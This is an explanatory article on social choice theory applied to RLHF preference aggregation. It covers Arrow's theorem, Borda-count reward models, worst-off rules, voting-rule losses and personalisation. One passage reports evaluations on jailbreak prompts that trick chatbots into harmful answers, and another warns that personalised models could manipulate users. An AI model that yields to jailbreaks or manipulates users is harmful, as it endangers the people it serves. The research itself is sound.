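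The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method based only on people's rankings has some such flaw. With at least three options, no such method can meet all four of his conditions. The method must produce a consistent group ranking whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must do so too. The order of two options in the group ranking must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

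Arrow used only rankings because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Utility here means how good an option is for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Amartya Sen's later proof that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If each person's scale has its own unit, we still can't say whether group 2's gap of two points outweighs group 1's gap of one. Arrow's conditions can be met if we can compare units, levels or a zero point between people.

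d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules go with which comparisons. They required independence and equal treatment of all persons, and that an option rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If we can compare people's gains but not their levels, the only rule that meets these requirements is to add up utilities. If we can compare levels but not gains, two further conditions lead to a rule called leximin, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. The two rules express very different moral views, but in this analysis the choice between them depends entirely on which comparisons between people are allowed.

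Some rules remain unavailable even when both gains and levels can be compared across people. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the possible rules must still ignore a range of concerns about distribution. For example, we might want to give extra weight to people who are worse off without ignoring everyone else. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's scores. Suppose one option gives two people scores of 0 and 9, and another gives them 3 each. The sums are 3 and 3.46, so the equal option wins. If the scale started at 1 instead of 0, the scores would be 1 and 10 against 4 and 4, and the unequal option would win by 4.16 to 4. This rule therefore also needs a meaningful zero.

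### A parallel with measurement invariance

These conditions resemble the levels of measurement invariance. Adding up utilities requires a common unit, much as metric invariance requires equal loadings. Helping the worst-off requires common levels, which scalar invariance would provide because it also requires equal intercepts. Combining rankings requires neither a common unit nor common levels, but it is subject to Arrow's theorem.

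This is only a parallel, because invariance concerns how a latent variable produces answers, while social choice theory concerns how much an outcome matters to people. Even if a rating measured the strength of a preference perfectly in both groups, that wouldn't prove that satisfying equally strong preferences benefits two people equally. An invariance test that misses a shift in all the intercepts also misses a doubling of all the loadings in group 2, because the model fits equally well if the loadings are equal and group 2's latent values vary twice as much.

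A developer needs less comparability than a survey researcher in one respect, because unequal intercepts don't affect which reply has the higher average rating as long as the same people rate both.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, point out that earlier theorists mostly assumed, without justification, that people's utilities can be compared. They propose that utilities share a unit if adding a given amount of something external, such as a good, always raises everyone's utility by the same number. In principle, developers could ask users how many extra seconds they would wait to get Q instead of P, and use seconds as the unit. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that such a unit measures how people feel, and a second of waiting may be a greater burden on a busy person. They also show that several units can be valid for the same preferences and lead to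 different group decisions.

One convenient solution is to rescale each person's scores so that their least preferred option gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. With only two replies, the gap between them becomes 1 for everyone, so averaging becomes majority rule. P then wins, because the rescaling removes any evidence that group 2 cares more. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the moral objection that such rescaling treats someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, as long as each gets their favourite.

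### What happens when developers pool comparisons

Annotators often choose between replies instead of scoring them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the chatbot with a reward model fitted to these choices, usually by means of the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing a over b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r is a reply's reward. If reply a's reward is 1 higher than reply b's, people should choose reply a 73% of the time. Each reply has a single reward, as if one slightly inconsistent person had made all the choices.

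Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree, the rewards rank replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The result assumes unlimited data, a flexible reward model and pairs of replies drawn evenly from all possible pairs.

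Suppose annotators also see a third reply, R, to which group 1 gives a 1 and group 2 a 2. If everyone always chooses the reply they rate higher, the shares are:

| Reply | Preferred to P | Preferred to Q | Preferred to R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks Q first, although most people prefer P to each of the other replies. Without R, it would have ranked P first. If R had instead been a reply that group 1 placed between P and Q and group 2 placed last, P would have won by 80% to 40%. Each person's preference between P and Q is the same in all three cases, so the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. The replies that developers happen to include can therefore determine which group's preferred reply ranks first.

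Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If everyone in group 1 falsely claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's average would drop to 40%, R's would rise to 50%, and P would win with 60%.

Pooling can also neglect people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users a little and harms poorer students a lot. The researchers prove that if annotators always pick the reply they prefer, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. But if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every reply, the Borda count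 and average utility produce the same ranking.

### Can inconsistent choices reveal how strongly people feel?

People don't always pick the reply they prefer, and they make more mistakes when their preference is weak. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula describes each user's choices, with their scores as the rewards. People in group 1, whose scores for P and Q differ by 1, choose P 73% of the time. People in group 2, whose scores differ by 2, choose Q 88% of the time. Q wins 51% of the comparisons even though 60% of people prefer P, because group 2's stronger preferences show up as more consistent choices.

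This works only if both groups are equally consistent when they feel equally strongly. If people in group 2 choose Q only 73% of the time because they are tired or reading in a second language, Q wins only 45% of the comparisons across both groups, so it loses. This has the same effect as halving group 2's unit, and we can't tell from the choices alone whether these people care less or choose less carefully. Annotators differ in consistency, as the PluriHarms ratings showed.

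Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a single number, β, describes how consistently everyone chooses. This amounts to assuming a common unit. They then ask how much average utility a training method can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

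β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, someone who values two replies as differently as possible picks the one they value more 99% of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad. It can worsen exponentially as β increases if developers also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. These figures are for the least favourable populations, and typical losses may be much smaller.

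### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead proposes fitting a separate reward model for each group and training the chatbot to raise the expected reward of the group for which it is lowest. It cites the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the utility of whoever has least. It argues that a single reward model can't represent diverse preferences, and that a chatbot built for everyone shouldn't favour the majority.

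The worst-off rule requires comparable levels, which pairwise comparisons don't provide. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the comparisons unchanged. If each group has its own reward model, each model has its own arbitrary zero. Adding 4 to group 2's rewards would fit the group's choices equally well but change the worst-off rule's result from Q to P.

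Developers can set the zero of each person's utility scale by convention. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's gain relative to choosing between the options at random. In the example, P then gives group 1 a gain of 0.5 and group 2 a loss of 1, while Q gives group 1 a loss of 0.5 and group 2 a gain of 1. The worst-off rule picks Q because its largest loss is smaller, and adding 4 to group 2's scores no longer changes the choice. But the choice now depends on the units of each group's scores, and dividing group 2's scores by 4 would make the rule pick P. "Worst-off" also now means the group that loses most from the decision, rather than the group with the lowest utility.

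The method also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive. Developers must also decide which groups count. If they define groups by country, a country's average can hide a dissatisfied minority.

### Voting rules as training methods

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) replaces the Borda count with other voting rules by changing the loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. One of its loss functions imitates Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others each one beats by majority. Another imitates Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules would rank P first in the example with three replies, because a majority prefers P to each of the other two.

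These rules use only the direction of each choice, so they don't require comparable units or levels. They also ignore how strongly people feel, so the majority in the Pell Grant example would win under Copeland's rule however large the loss to poorer students. Arrow's theorem still applies, and both rules violate its independence condition. An and colleagues prove that their Copeland loss gives the higher reward to the majority's choice in any single pair, but no set of rewards can do this for every pair when the majorities form a cycle. The evidence for the losses consists of proofs and experiments with artificial data.

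Nash learning from human feedback deals with cycles by choosing at random. It finds a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average, and in the cycle of P, Q and R it would give each reply a third of the time. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Gölz and colleagues show that no other method can guarantee a better worst case for average utility. The mixture depends only on how often people choose each reply over another, but the guarantee also depends on the assumption that everyone chooses equally consistently. Where one reply beats all the others, the method may give that reply to everyone, including the people who dislike it.

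### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can also estimate a range of utilities for each reply, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. Their simplest version estimates an average and a spread. The spread is wide if people's choices about a reply conflict in ways that its text doesn't explain.

One test of the method used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model's training data didn't include which question each annotator had answered. When the model was trained on both sets of judgments, differences between replies accounted for 53% of the variation in estimated utility, compared with 89% when it was trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 77% only on the harmlessness judgments. The method had therefore detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

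The researchers then scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its estimated utilities, which penalises replies that people disagree about. They tested this on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the best model using the cautious scoring. That model was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

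Differences between annotators from different countries may be harder to detect than a deliberate mixture of two tasks. The method also can't show why people disagree about a reply. Looking at the lowest estimates resembles the worst-off rule, but a low estimate shows only that some people may like the reply much less than others, because comparisons don't record how well off anyone would be. A cautious developer could also end up with bland replies, because a reply that many people love and some dislike would score poorly.

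### Giving people different replies

If group 1 gets P and group 2 gets Q, everyone receives the reply they prefer. The average score rises to 4.2, and no other assignment would be better even if a group's units or levels changed. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalising whenever possible, because a model trained for the average user may suit nobody well. Gârbacea cites results from LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language models, where adapting to individuals improved performance by 15–30%. These gains show that personalisation can work, but not that a model has learned someone's values.

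Personalisation avoids comparing people, but the system has to learn each person's preferences. It can't reliably infer them from nationality, because people within a country differ too much. Gârbacea warns that personalised models could manipulate people, trap them in filter bubbles or lock in their current values, and proposes keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Somebody would have to set those limits, and people will disagree about them too.

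An intermediate approach is to adapt replies to groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for groups that can overlap, such as Brazilians and people over 60. They compare each group's average utility with what the best single policy for that group would have achieved, so they don't have to decide whether one group's gain outweighs another's loss. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group got about 93% of the utility its own best policy would have provided (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78% under Nash learning (1.28).

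The theory behind the method assumes that developers know each user's groups and that everyone is equally consistent in their choices. Small groups also raise the cost of annotation, because developers need about ten times as many annotators overall to get the same precision for a group with 1% of the users as for one with 10%.

An AI system cannot give each person a separate reply when a single decision affects several people, such as the decision about who should receive a donated kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in such cases, developers can maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, and that the weights are comparable between people.

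They also examine random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. In the example, this selects P 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time, whatever units or levels the groups use. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's answers matter only if she is picked. But the strength of people's preferences doesn't affect the result, so a person with a slight preference can impose a large loss on everyone else.
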